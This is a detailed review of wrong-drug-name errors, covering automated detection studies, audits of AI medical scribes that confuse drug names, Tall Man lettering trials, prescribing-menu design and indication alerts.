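Some errors leave a trace that nobody has to report, because the patient receives a drug for a condition they do not have. Rash-Foanio, Galanter and colleagues (2017), in *Automated detection of look-alike/sound-alike medication errors*, developed a program that flags an order when all of the following are true:

- no diagnosis in the patient's record justifies the drug
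- another drug's name is more similar to it than a set limit
- that other drug treats a condition the patient does have

For example, the program could flag an order for hydralazine if the patient's record mentioned itching but no heart or blood pressure problem. This approach found the 11 mistaken orders for cycloserine at the Chicago hospital, which then added a warning to its ordering software.

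Lambert, Galanter and colleagues (2019), in *Automated detection of wrong-drug prescribing errors*, extended the method to 509 drugs, using about eight years of records from a Chicago hospital and its clinics. They first removed orders that the method could not judge well, including orders for drugs with many uses, such as steroids and painkillers, for drugs that a patient had received more than once, and for patients with few recorded diagnoses. That left 488,481 of 5.7 million orders, of which the program flagged 2,404. Clinicians checked the charts for 506 of the flagged orders and confirmed 61 errors, or 12.1%.

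The share of true errors depended heavily on how similar the names were, which the researchers scored by averaging ten measures:

| Similarity of the two names | Orders flagged | Charts checked | Errors confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 to 0.49 | 2,105 | 285 | 14 | 5% |
| 0.49 to 0.61 | 241 | 164 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.61 to 0.76 | 58 | 57 | 40 | 70% |

The overall 12.1% is too high, because the clinicians checked almost every flag for the most similar names but only about one in seven for the least similar. Adjusting for this gives roughly 140 true errors among all 2,404 flags, or 6%, half the paper's total of 290. About two thirds of the 140 would involve the least similar names, although that estimate is based on only 14 confirmed cases. A hospital that checked only the most similar names would waste little time on false alarms but would probably miss most of the errors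 the program can find.

Checking the form of the drug ordered can remove some false alarms. In 136 of the checked cases, the drug that the program identified as the intended one did not come in that form, and none of these was a true error. Tramadol, for instance, does not come as eye drops, so an order for timolol eye drops is unlikely to be a mistake for it. Leaving out such cases raised the share of true errors to 16.5%. Each chart took about 3.3 minutes to check, so a reviewer would still need about 20 minutes to find each error.

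The search did find errors that other methods had missed. Nine of the 29 confused pairs, including the antihistamine levocetirizine and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, had never appeared in a published case report. The search also showed the direction of the errors. For example, clinicians ordered valganciclovir when they apparently meant valacyclovir 12 times, but made the opposite mistake only 3 times.

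Lambert and colleagues could not measure how many errors the program missed. The estimated 140 or so errors it found come to 0.3 per 1,000 orders, while earlier research they cite puts wrong-drug errors from all causes at about one per 1,000 prescriptions. Zacher, Cunningham and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of potential look-alike/sound-alike medication errors using Veterans Affairs administrative databases*, searched another set of records for 20 look-alike pairs. They too needed chart review to establish the actual error rate.

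The method would miss some errors that begin in AI-written notes. It ignores repeat orders on the assumption that nobody renews a wrong drug, but a wrong name in a list of current medicines can lead a colleague to renew one. If the scribe also writes a diagnosis that fits the wrong drug, and that diagnosis enters the record, the record will no longer show a mismatch between drug and diagnosis.

### What doctors report about AI scribes

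Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco submitted through an AI scribe made by Abridge. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used it for 50,123 patient visits. They commented on 467 of the notes, or 0.93%.

The researchers used software to group the comments by topic and set aside 77 that did not concern safety. Of the remaining 390, 72 (18.5%) fell into a group about medication errors. These included misspelled drug names, wrong doses, invented details and vague instructions for changing a dose gradually. The paper does not report how many of the 72 involved a wrong name.

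Those 72 comments amount to 1.4 per 1,000 visits, but that is not an error rate. Only 55 doctors wrote any comments, and one of them wrote 151. A separate group of comments about sleep medicine seems to come largely from one specialist. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors can also correct a note without commenting on it. Doctors also can't report errors they don't notice. A misspelled drug name is easier to spot than a correctly spelled name for the wrong drug, so substitutions are probably the most undercounted errors in the comments.

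*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes evidence of the same problem in British patients' experiences, drawing on findings from Healthwatch England, which represents people who use health services. According to the article, 27 AI scribes are in use and regulators treat none of them as a medical device. Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the regulator, but that duty does not cover other products, so any count of scribe errors in England depends heavily on reports from hospitals, surgeries and patients.

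### Tests on simulated consultations

Researchers can avoid the reporting problem by giving a scribe a consultation whose content they know and checking the note themselves. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed tests of this kind on scribes that the province had approved for doctors to buy. Scribes from 20 suppliers each processed two simulated consultations, and all 20 had some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The problems included wrongly recorded prescriptions and missing mental health details, Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports. The auditor warned that the errors could lead to inadequate or harmful treatment plans.

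Two test consultations are enough to show that a scribe makes mistakes, but not how often it confuses drug names. A scribe that confused drug names in one consultation out of 50 would have a 96% chance of making no such error in either test.

Biro and colleagues' larger test found errors in 31 of 44 notes (70%), with an average of 2.9 per note. Even if none of the ten wrong outputs was a confused name, 44 notes are too few to rule out a true rate of such errors as high as about 7% of notes. A senior doctor had also edited the scripts for clarity, which may have removed some of the unclear speech that leads to misheard names.

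### "One note in three"

Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems, ran a much larger audit. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. They used all 57 mock consultations in PriMock57, 45 simulated American visits and 40 consultations they wrote themselves. The scribes received no patient records.

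Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven of them for one particular type of error. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, and were told to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Several searches often found the same error, so the researchers estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors. At least one finding remained in 177 notes (31.3%).

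The rate depends on the choice of consultations. It was 43.4% for PriMock57 but 13.5% for ten consultations that one of the researchers wrote without knowing which errors the others had tried to provoke. Invented patient identities and calendar dates would also be less likely in a clinic where the scribe can see the patient's record, and without them the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A doctor on the research team accepted 20 of 21, and an outside clinician accepted 12 of 12. They also accepted all 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed in without labeling them. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when asked to confirm a mistake.

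The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines, with about 47 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues describe three cases in the audit that involve a wrong drug name:

- A doctor prescribed Cetraben, the skin moisturiser, and the note listed cetirizine, the antihistamine.
- A patient took ibuprofen for period pain, and the note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.
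- A patient's name was inaudible in the recording, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

Only the Cetraben case is clearly a near-miss term. Turning ibuprofen into nifedipine takes nine edits, a similarity of 0.10, so spelling does not explain that error. A reader of the note would still see a real drug name, correctly spelled. "Gemzar" replaced a person's name, not a clinical term, and because the name was inaudible, nobody can tell whether it sounded similar. The error could still do harm if other software scanned the note for drug names and added a cancer treatment to the patient's medication list.

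All three errors came from one product, which the paper calls Scribe C. This is only weak evidence that the other products are safer, because the researchers did not test them all the same way. Scribes B and C worked from recordings, but Scribe A worked from written transcripts and so could not mishear anything. Because Scribe A produced 282 of the 565 notes, about half the notes carried no risk of mishearing, and the audit probably underestimates sound-alike errors.

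Fox and colleagues also chose not to search specifically for errors in drug names and codes. Doing so properly would have required terminologies such as RxNorm and SNOMED CT, which their method did not use. The three cases must therefore have turned up in searches for other problems. The researchers stress that they did not measure this type of error, and that its absence from their results does not mean its rate is zero.

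### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues tested how much their result depended on the instruction to reject any error that the models could defend rejecting. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, this time telling it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts were the same.

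When the instruction changed from strict to lenient, the share of proposed errors that the model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model had a smaller effect. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 upheld 17.8% of the proposed errors and confirmed at least one in 54.8% of the notes.

This makes it hard to compare audits. Omissions made up 83% and 54% of the errors in the two products that Biro and colleagues tested, but only 23.1% of the findings in *One note in three*. The reviewers differed, and the scribes may have too. The strict models upheld just 6.1% of the omissions put to them, because there was usually an argument that the note did not need the missing fact. NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain its error rate from the supplier but, according to Fox and colleagues,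 sets no standard for measuring that rate. Two suppliers could therefore quote very different rates for equally accurate products.

A count of wrong drug names should be less sensitive to such instructions, because a drug name can be checked directly against the transcript. The strict models upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of the invented facts, which are just as easy to check. Reviewers would still have to agree on a few rules, such as whether replacing a brand name with the correct generic name counts as an error.

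Composo has a commercial interest in persuading hospitals to evaluate their scribes, which is a reason for caution about the headline rate, though the specific examples do not depend on that rate. However, the researchers published their prompts, the evidence from the transcripts and the large effect of their own instructions.

### Comparisons with human-written notes

An error rate for AI notes does not show whether they are worse than the notes they replace. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes to compare with, but they summarise studies that did.

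In the largest of these studies to compare several products, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave five standard primary care cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 people. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were which, scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality. They used a version of PDQI-9, a rating scale that has not always given consistent results. When two raters in an earlier study used it to score the same 220 emergency department notes, their scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

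Palm and colleagues (2025), who have ties to a scribe supplier, reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. Raters answered a single yes-or-no question about each note. Doctors do not usually invent facts in a fifth of their notes, so the raters probably also counted reasonable inferences and information from outside the recording as hallucinations.

These results suggest that AI notes are somewhat worse overall, but neither quality scores nor hallucination rates show whether AI scribes or doctors confuse drug names more often. An AI scribe might confuse them less often than a doctor who types while listening. In a survey that Dai and colleagues analysed, some doctors said the software reduced the mistakes and typing errors they make when taking notes during a conversation.

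### A separate count of near-miss terms

The UCSF, MedStar and Composo studies all include near-miss terms in broader categories. A separate rate would use the number of clinical terms spoken as its denominator, since a scribe can only confuse a drug name that comes up. A rate per note would make the same scribe look safer in a clinic for healthy young adults than in one for elderly patients who take ten medicines each.

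For every term, researchers would compare the recording, the transcript, the draft and the signed note. The first mismatch would show whether the speech recogniser or the language model made the error, and the signed note would show whether the clinician caught it. Researchers would then label each wrong term as a blend, a substitution or an invented name, and record how similar it is to the right one. Pairs below a fixed similarity threshold, such as ibuprofen and nifedipine, would be counted separately. Clinicians would also need to write notes for the same consultations, so that the same reviewers could judge both sets by the same rules.

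A study measuring how often AI scribes confuse drug names would have to be large. If a scribe confuses one drug name in 1,000 and the average consultation mentions five, there would be about one confusion in every 200 consultations, so an audit of 142 consultations might well find none. Researchers would need about 8,000 consultations to find 40 confusions, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third.

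Researchers could write a small set of consultations full of easily confused drug names and play them to an AI scribe with realistic background noise, much as the pharmacy studies made drug names hard to hear. This would show which names the scribe confuses, but not how often it confuses them in ordinary practice. A hospital could also automatically log every drug name that a clinician changes in a draft. The log would cover thousands of real consultations without relying on anyone to file a report, but it would miss the errors that clinicians overlook.

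### What a shared list of AI confusions would need to record

Hospitals could pool the confusions they find in AI notes, as they do for human errors through the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP). The ISMP list (2023) has two columns, one for a drug and one for a name that people have confused with it. Each pair appears in both orders, so readers cannot tell which drug the prescriber wanted. The list also doesn't show whether someone misread the name, misheard it or picked the wrong one from a menu. For example, it pairs the blood thinner Coumadin with the diabetes drug Avandia, but those names look alike mainly in handwriting, which an AI scribe does not read.

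That format suits a poster or a warning on a pharmacy shelf, where staff need to watch for both drugs anyway. A list of AI confusions would need more detail to help developers reproduce an error and hospitals choose a check. The Cetraben case shows how much of that detail is missing even from a thorough audit:

| What to record | Why it matters | The Cetraben case |
|---|---|---|
| The intended term and the written term, in that order | A scribe may make the error in only one direction | Cetraben became cetirizine |
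| The kind of near-miss term | Different kinds need different checks | Substitution |
| The step that produced it | Developers need to know whether to correct the speech recogniser or the language model | Not reported |
| The product, with its version or the date | A later update may remove the error or add new ones | "Scribe C", in June or August 2026 |
| The number of errors and of times the term came up | One error in two mentions is far more worrying than one in 2,000 | Not reported |
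| Who or what caught it | An error that a clinician missed needs another safeguard | AI reviewers; no clinician had to sign the note |

Blends and invented names would need their own entries, because a list of real drugs that people confuse would not include them. An entry for "basilar ganglia" would give "basal ganglia" as the intended term. An entry for an invented name such as "dimicillin" would have to leave the intended drug blank unless someone had checked the recording.

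Fox and colleagues published only short fragments of the AI notes because suppliers' terms of service can restrict republication. A pair of confused drug names is short enough to quote, but hospitals would also need to know which product made the error, and the researchers chose not to name the three they tested. Even with the name, a hospital might not know whether its own software still made the error, because none of the suppliers gave the researchers a version number.

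## Changing how names look and how they are selected

Once people have confused two drug names, a manufacturer can rename one of the drugs, a hospital can print the names differently, or a software supplier can change the menu that lists them. These controls have been used against human errors for decades, but they all depend on someone comparing names or choosing between them, which often does not happen when an AI scribe writes the name.

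### Renaming a drug: Brintellix to Trintellix

The antidepressant Brintellix (vortioxetine) went on sale in the United States in September 2013, two years after the anti-clotting drug Brilinta (ticagrelor). According to *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors*, the FDA received 50 reports of confusion between them in 21 months, and in 12 cases someone supplied the wrong drug. The agency issued a warning in July 2015, but reports continued, and in May 2016 it approved a new name, Trintellix. The companies said the original name was "fully screened prior to launch", according to Psychiatric News' *Antidepressant Brintellix to Be Marketed as Trintellix Beginning in June 2016* (2016).

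A simple spelling score would not have flagged Brintellix and Brilinta as similar. Both names start with "Bri" and contain "int", but turning one into the other takes seven edits, a similarity of only 0.30. The new name, Trintellix, changes one letter and lowers the similarity to 0.20. The change probably helps more by moving the drug from B to T in every alphabetical list.

The effect of the new name is hard to measure because reports had already fallen while the drug was still called Brintellix. FDA (2016) counted five more reports in the nine months between the warning and the approval of the new name, or about 0.6 a month, down from about 2.4. The warning may have made staff more careful, or they may have stopped reporting a problem that everyone knew about. Any further fall after June 2016 could have had the same causes.

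One of the five reports describes an error like those an AI scribe could cause. A patient was correctly taking Brilinta, a blood thinner, but staff had confused it with Brintellix in the medication record. Because they did not know about the blood thinner, they took no precautions for a lung biopsy, which led to bleeding and a partial lung collapse.

Renaming a drug can also reduce this kind of error in AI-written notes, because the spoken names become easier to tell apart. But the old name remains in old records, in the text that models are trained on, and in Europe, where regulators authorised vortioxetine as Brintellix and ticagrelor as Brilique. A speech recogniser trained on few examples of "Trintellix" might write "Brintellix" instead. That would still be the right drug, but it would put the confusing name back into an American record. A supplier could prevent this by having the software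 replace the old name with the new one, but only in the United States.

Renaming is also slow and rare. Brintellix kept its American name for almost three years, and a generic name normally never changes. Renaming cannot fix blends and invented names, because there is no product to rename.

### How Tall Man lettering works

Tall Man lettering capitalises the letters that differ between similar names, and ISMP (2023) publishes the recommended capitals in two lists, one that the FDA began in 2001 and one that ISMP has kept since 2008. To choose the letters, ISMP follows a method called the CD3 rule where it can. For the cancer drugs vinblastine and vincristine, it works like this:

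1. Read from the left until two or more letters differ, and capitalise everything from there on. This gives vinBLASTINE and vinCRISTINE.
2. Read from the right, and return the shared ending to lower case if it has two or more letters. This gives vinBLAstine and vinCRIstine.

The rule compares two names at a time, but many names belong to larger look-alike groups. Hydralazine, for example, must be distinguished from both hydroxyzine and hydromorphone. The three appear on the FDA's list as hydrALAZINE, hydrOXYzine and HYDROmorphone, whereas applying the rule to hydralazine and hydroxyzine alone would give hydrALAzine.

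### Laboratory tests of Tall Man lettering

In *A systematic literature review of LASA error interventions*, Bryan, Aronson and colleagues searched for controlled tests of any measure against name confusion, including barcodes and changes to ordering software. Only six studies met their criteria, and all six tested Tall Man lettering in laboratories. The table gives the error rates from these studies, with accuracy figures converted to error rates. One study tested nurses in three experiments.

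| Participants | Task | Errors in ordinary type | Errors with Tall Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 health professionals | Decide whether a name just shown is among five others | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 40 pharmacy students | Decide whether two names are the same | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| 40 health workers | Spot the name that changes in a flickering grid of labels | 14.1% | 4.9% |
| 30 student nurses | Decide whether the names on two bottles are the same | 6.8% | 2.9% (with bold type) |
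| 15 practising nurses | Decide whether the names on two bottles are the same | 7.3% | 3.8% (with bold type) |
| 15 practising nurses | Recognise names from memory | 3.4% | 12.8% (with bold type) |
| 40 nurses | Memorise a name, then find it on a mock pharmacy shelf | 2.2% | 2.7% (no significant difference) |
| 11 pharmacists and technicians | Decide whether two names are the same | 0.91 errors per person | 0.91 errors per person |

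Bryan and colleagues count four of the six studies as favourable and call the lettering marginally effective. They rate the evidence as low-quality, partly because the participants were volunteers who could see which names had capitals. They count the study of nurses as favourable even though errors rose in its memory experiment, a result that the review's summary omits.

The capitals may help partly because people know what they are for. Bryan and colleagues call this a "quasi-placebo effect", in which people who know that capitals mark a risky name take more care with it. *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?* (Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter) describes a study in which the lettering had no effect until the experimenters told participants its purpose. Most clinicians will have heard the explanation, but they are unlikely to keep it in mind through a long shift as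 they would during a short experiment.

A more realistic test took place at University Hospital Zurich in 2020. Thirty intensive care nurses wore eye-tracking glasses in a real treatment room. Each nurse did ten trials, reading a drug name and concentration on the hospital's computer system and then picking the matching syringe from ten with similar names. They picked the wrong syringe in 8 of 150 trials with ordinary labels and 1 of 150 with Tall Man labels. The difference was statistically significant, but with only nine errors in total, the true benefit could be much smaller than the measured one. Only 37% of the nurses already knew about Tall Man lettering, and 60% said afterwards that it was not helpful.

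The Zurich nurses looked longer at names with capitals and went back to them more often, especially when the capitals came in the middle or at the end. This suggests they were comparing the labels more carefully. But *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* describes an earlier experiment in which participants spent less time looking at the wrong packs when the names had capitals, 1.42 seconds against 1.90. Capitals might prompt extra checking in one task and help people reject a wrong name faster in another.

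### The study of 42 children's hospitals

The largest test of Tall Man lettering in real hospitals found no benefit. In 2007 the Joint Commission recommended the lettering as one way for American hospitals to meet a safety goal, and many adopted it. Researchers led by Chris Feudtner at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia then looked for a fall in errors, using pharmacy data from more than 1.6 million stays at 42 children's hospitals between 2004 and 2012.

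The researchers could not observe errors directly, so they looked for suspicious drug changes within four days. For example, if a child received hydroxyzine on the first day and hydralazine on the next three, the first order may have been a mistake that someone corrected. AHRQ PSNet's *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors* reports that the researchers chose 12 such confusions in advance. They took the pairs from ISMP's list of confused names and converted brand names to generic ones.

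Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Tall Man Lettering Falls Short as Error Prevention Strategy* reports about 0.9 potential errors per 1,000 stays, or roughly 1,500 over nine years. The rate did not drop around 2007 or decline afterwards.

Lambert and colleagues praised the size of the study but listed several reasons why it could have missed a real effect:

- Nobody recorded which hospitals used Tall Man lettering, when they started or which names they applied it to.
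- Converting brand names to generic ones removed some of the similarity. Prozac resembles Prograf, but their generic names, fluoxetine and tacrolimus, look nothing alike.
- The method detected only errors that someone corrected within four days, and nobody checked the patients' charts to confirm them.
- Capitals can prevent misreading, but the data also included errors of hearing and memory.

Another problem is that the study's error count would rise if capitals helped a nurse notice a wrong drug that would otherwise have gone uncorrected, which could hide a fall in the number of errors made. The study is therefore weak evidence of how capitals affect a reader who sees them, and better evidence that recommending them nationally did not produce a visible improvement.

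ISMP argues that the laboratory results are enough to justify a measure as simple as the lettering without waiting for conclusive proof. Lambert and colleagues disagree. They point out that when hospitals widely adopted the lettering in 2007, only two published experiments had measured its effect on errors. Those experiments involved 88 lay people in total, and only one found a reduction. They also argue that even a harmless measure takes time that hospital software staff could spend on something more effective. A trial that randomly assigned hospitals to use the lettering or not could settle the matter. Lambert leads a four-year, FDA-funded research project on the lettering, and ISMP is taking part.

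### Capitals in an AI transcript

Julia Scott, the pharmacist who warned about AI scribes and spoken drug names, asked in The Pharmaceutical Journal whether hospitals will need a second AI system to add Tall Man lettering to the scribes' transcripts. The lettering would draw the "lazy human eye" to misheard words. The article does not mention any test of this idea.

Her example is a favorable case for the proposal. If a scribe transcribes "penicillin" as "penicillamine", the highlighted transcript would list an allergy to penicillAMINE. A doctor who notices the capitals has good reason to stop, because penicillin allergies are common, penicillamine allergies are very rare, and the doctor has just heard the patient say "penicillin".

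Most cases are less favourable. The laboratory experiments always gave participants the right name, either beside the other name or just before it. A nurse at a medicine cabinet also has an order to compare with the label. A finished note has only one name. If the scribe wrote hydralazine for hydroxyzine, the reader sees hydrALAZINE, which emphasises the letters of the wrong drug. A doctor who remembers prescribing hydroxyzine may notice, but a colleague who reads the note six months later has nothing to compare it with. In the two experiments that relied most on memory, Tall Man lettering did not help, and in one of them it seemed to do harm. Both were small, but their tasks are closer to reviewing a draft than comparing two bottles is.

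Capitals would also appear on too many correct names. A patient's medication list might include metFORMIN for diabetes, amLODIPine for blood pressure, FLUoxetine for depression and traMADol for pain, all common drugs with recommended capitals. If every name on the list has capitals, they no longer draw attention to the one that is wrong.

Other errors would not be highlighted, because the two lists don't include cetirizine, Cetraben, blends or invented names. Software could compare each term with the nearest real one and capitalise the difference, giving "basILAR ganglia", but software that can do that has already found the error and should report it instead.

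The same applies to substitutions. Any software that can select which letters of hydralazine to capitalise must also be able to identify hydroxyzine as the similar name. It could show both names with their usual uses, such as "hydralazine (blood pressure), not hydroxyzine (itching)". The reader could then compare the two names, which is necessary for capitals to help. The display would still interrupt the reader for many correct names, so a supplier would have to limit it to the riskiest pairs or to cases with some other sign of error.

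### Menus that offer the wrong drug

The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that after a London teaching hospital switched from paper to electronic prescribing, illegible orders and wrong doses became less common, but orders for the wrong drug became more common. It also reports that a three-week-old baby, Sidra Aliabase, died in May 2024 after a doctor who meant to prescribe sodium chloride chose sodium acid phosphate from a drop-down menu.

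NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) explains how menus lead staff to record penicillin allergies as penicillamine allergies. Some systems let staff search for an allergy either by drug or by drug group. "Penicillin" is the name of a group, so someone who types "penicill" in the drug search sees only penicillamine. Other systems list drugs and groups together in alphabetical order, so penicillamine appears before penicillin.

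NHS England found 315 relevant reports from 2021 to 2023. In one case, a nursing home resident with a known penicillin allergy died after receiving penicillin for an infection. The patient's general practice record listed the allergy as penicillamine. Staff rated the other incidents as causing low or no harm, mostly because someone noticed the error in time. The alert warns that shared records can spread a wrong allergy entry from one organisation to the rest of the health system.

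The alert gave organisations until 20 November 2026 to find every patient with a recorded penicillamine allergy and review the entry. They cannot replace the word automatically, because a few patients really are allergic to penicillamine. An unnecessary penicillin allergy label is also harmful, since it leads doctors to use less effective antibiotics. About 6% of patients have a penicillin allergy label, and NHS England estimates that up to 90–95% of these labels are inaccurate. Software that automatically "corrected" penicillamine to penicillin in AI-written notes could likewise erase a real penicillamine allergy or add an unnecessary penicillin label.

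To prevent new errors, the alert recommends changing the search terms and showing a warning when someone selects penicillamine. NHS England asked the suppliers of the underlying drug data whether they could fix the problem for everyone at once, but local settings differ too much for such a fix to eliminate the risk.

### How many letters to type

A menu can also require more letters before it offers any names. The best-known case for this is that of a Tennessee nurse whose patient died after she gave vecuronium instead of the sedative Versed, a brand of midazolam. Her first search for Versed in an automated dispensing cabinet did not find it, because the cabinet was not set up to search by brand name. Another search, for just the letters "VE", offered vecuronium. Scanning the drug's barcode might have exposed the mistake, but the radiology department had no scanners for this.

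After the death, safety organisations in the United States pressed for cabinets to require at least five letters. The table shows how many letters it takes to separate some of the pairs discussed so far, if the menu matches names from the beginning:

| Names | Opening characters in common | Characters needed | Does a five-letter rule separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versed, vecuronium | 2 | 3 | Yes |
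| Hydroxyzine, hydralazine | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Procarbazine, prochlorperazine | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Cyclosporine, cycloserine | 6 | 7 | No |
| Mercaptamine, mercaptopurine | 7 | 8 | No |
| Sodium chloride, sodium acid phosphate | 7, with the space | 8 | No |
| Penicillin, penicillamine | 8 | 9 | No |

Some menus also match letters in the middle of a name. In Scott's example, a search for "gaba" brings up both gabapentin and pregabalin, while "gabap" brings up only gabapentin. She cautions that requiring more letters makes the software less convenient. A nine-letter minimum would separate penicillin from penicillamine, but staff would have to type nine letters for every drug, and it would still fail in a system where the drug search does not include penicillin.

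Scott also suggests breaking the alphabetical order so that penicillin and penicillamine are not next to each other. A laboratory study of mock drug packs on a screen provides some support for this. Having several similar names close together made lay people less accurate and slowed pharmacy staff down, while Tall Man lettering had no effect. ISMP's newsroom carries a call for standardised search and "smarter logic" in dispensing cabinets, which suggests that cabinets still differ in how they find a name.

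A selection step can also help people notice their own mistakes. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* (Waterson, Al-Jaber and colleagues, 2020) covers a year of records from 2,044 infusion pumps at a hospital in Riyadh. Nurses choose a drug from a list on the pump, which then displays the drug's name. The researchers counted 10,017 cases in which a user cancelled one drug and quickly programmed another, about one for every 105 infusions started from the list. The correction took 27 seconds on average.

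Waterson and colleagues conclude that the results support showing full names in Tall Man lettering on the pumps. But they had no pumps without the lettering for comparison, and some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. Some of the cancellations may also have been changes of plan. The records are better evidence that people often pick the wrong name and can correct the mistake within seconds when the screen shows their choice and they know which drug they want.

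### When AI text reaches a menu

A minimum-letter rule prevents errors that begin with a short search, but an AI scribe writes whole names. If the draft says "hydralazine", that eleven-letter name would satisfy any such rule, even if it is the wrong drug.

Whether a menu helps therefore depends on how the name gets from the note into an order. Suppose the doctor wanted hydroxyzine and signs a note that lists hydralazine:

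- If the name stays in the note as text, no menu is involved, and a later reader sees the wrong drug.
- If a colleague orders from the note, they type "hydral" and the menu correctly offers hydralazine. A well-designed menu makes it easier to order exactly the drug that the note names, right or wrong.
- If software converts the note into a draft order by matching the name to a drug list, it finds an exact match, and nobody has to choose anything.
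- If the software instead makes the doctor who saw the patient choose the drug again, without filling in the scribe's answer, the doctor can supply the right name from memory. The minimum-letter rule then works as it does for any other order.

The menu can help protect the patient only in the last arrangement, which removes some of the convenience for which hospitals buy the software. A hospital could reserve it for new prescriptions, allergies and high-risk drugs. A list with the scribe's choice already highlighted would be a weaker safeguard, because the doctor could accept that choice with one click. Even someone who makes a real choice can choose wrongly, as the dictated order for procarbazine showed.

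An invented drug name such as "dimicillin" has no exact match in a drug list, so the software has to stop unless the supplier has programmed it to pick the closest name. That could turn an obvious error into an order for a real penicillin. A blend such as "basilar ganglia" would usually stay in the text of a report, where it wouldn't be checked against an order menu.

The penicillamine warning can carry over better than the other menu rules if suppliers attach it to the allergy field instead of the menu. It would then appear whether a receptionist chose "penicillamine" from a list or an AI scribe filled it in. The regular searches for recorded penicillamine allergies that NHS England suggests would also find the entry in either case. Both measures work because the error is known in advance and real penicillamine allergies are rare. A similar warning for hydralazine, a common drug, would mostly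 interrupt people who meant to write it.

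## Checking a name against the patient's condition

A warning about hydralazine would interrupt fewer people if it appeared only for patients with no condition that hydralazine treats. Drugs with similar names often have unrelated uses, so the patient's condition can reveal a mistake that isn't apparent from the name alone. A reader who knows that the patient has itchy skin and normal blood pressure has reason to question hydralazine.

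This second cue fails when both drugs treat the same condition. Morphine and hydromorphone both relieve pain, and insulin glargine and insulin lispro both treat diabetes. Drugs whose names share a class affix often treat the same condition. The cue is also weak for drugs with many uses. Propranolol treats high blood pressure, irregular heart rhythms, migraine and tremor, so many patients have a condition that would seem to justify it.

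Three common controls compare the drug with the patient's condition, and a fourth, barcode scanning, compares it with the order:

| Control | Stage it protects | What it compares | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication alert | Ordering | The drug with the diagnoses in the record | A wrong drug that suits any recorded diagnosis, or one that has no alert |
| Indication-based prescribing | Ordering | The drug with a condition the prescriber chooses | A wrong drug with the same use |
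| Pharmacist verification | Dispensing | The order with what the pharmacist knows about the patient | A wrong drug that seems reasonable for this patient |
| Barcode scanning | Mainly administration | The pack with the order | Any error already in the order |

### Indication alerts

Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, studied alerts at a Chicago hospital and its clinics. When a prescriber ordered one of a selected group of drugs, the software searched the problem list, the list of diagnoses in the patient's record. If no diagnosis on it justified the drug, an alert suggested likely ones. The prescriber could add one to the list, dismiss the alert or cancel the order.

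The hospital had introduced the alerts to fill gaps in its problem lists. Galanter and colleagues later searched almost six years of records for wrong-drug errors that the alerts had also stopped. They looked for cases in which a prescriber abandoned an order after an alert and, within five minutes, ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient. Two clinicians then read the charts, and the researchers counted a case only if neither clinician found a plausible reason for the first drug. Of 127,458 alerts, 176 met these criteria, or 1.4 per 1,000.

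In 100 of the 176 cases, the prescriber replaced fluticasone with fluticasone nasal spray, which is the same drug in another form. The other 76 cases were about one per 1,700 alerts. Hydralazine set off 4,346 alerts, which stopped two mix-ups with hydroxyzine and nine with other drugs.

That would be little benefit for the nuisance they cause if the alerts had no other purpose. Galanter and colleagues argue that catching errors adds no nuisance, because prescribers see the alerts anyway to keep the problem list complete. This argument is reasonable for a hospital that wants the alerts for that purpose, but weaker for one that would install them only to catch wrong names.

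The study had no comparison group, so some prescribers might have noticed their mistakes without an alert. It also could not count the errors that the alerts missed. A prescriber who ordered hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine would have seen no alert if the patient's problem list also included high blood pressure. Ordering hydroxyzine instead of hydralazine would never have set off an alert, because hydroxyzine was not in the selected group. The hospital had chosen drugs with few uses, since alerts for drugs with many uses tend to perform badly.

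One advantage of indication alerts for catching AI errors is that they don't need a list of confusable names. Only three of the 39 pairs that Galanter and colleagues found were on the most widely circulated list. The Chicago alerts also covered nifedipine's drug class. A scribe recorded nifedipine for a patient who took ibuprofen for period pain. If a colleague had tried to order nifedipine from that note, and the patient had no matching diagnosis, the alerts could have exposed the error.

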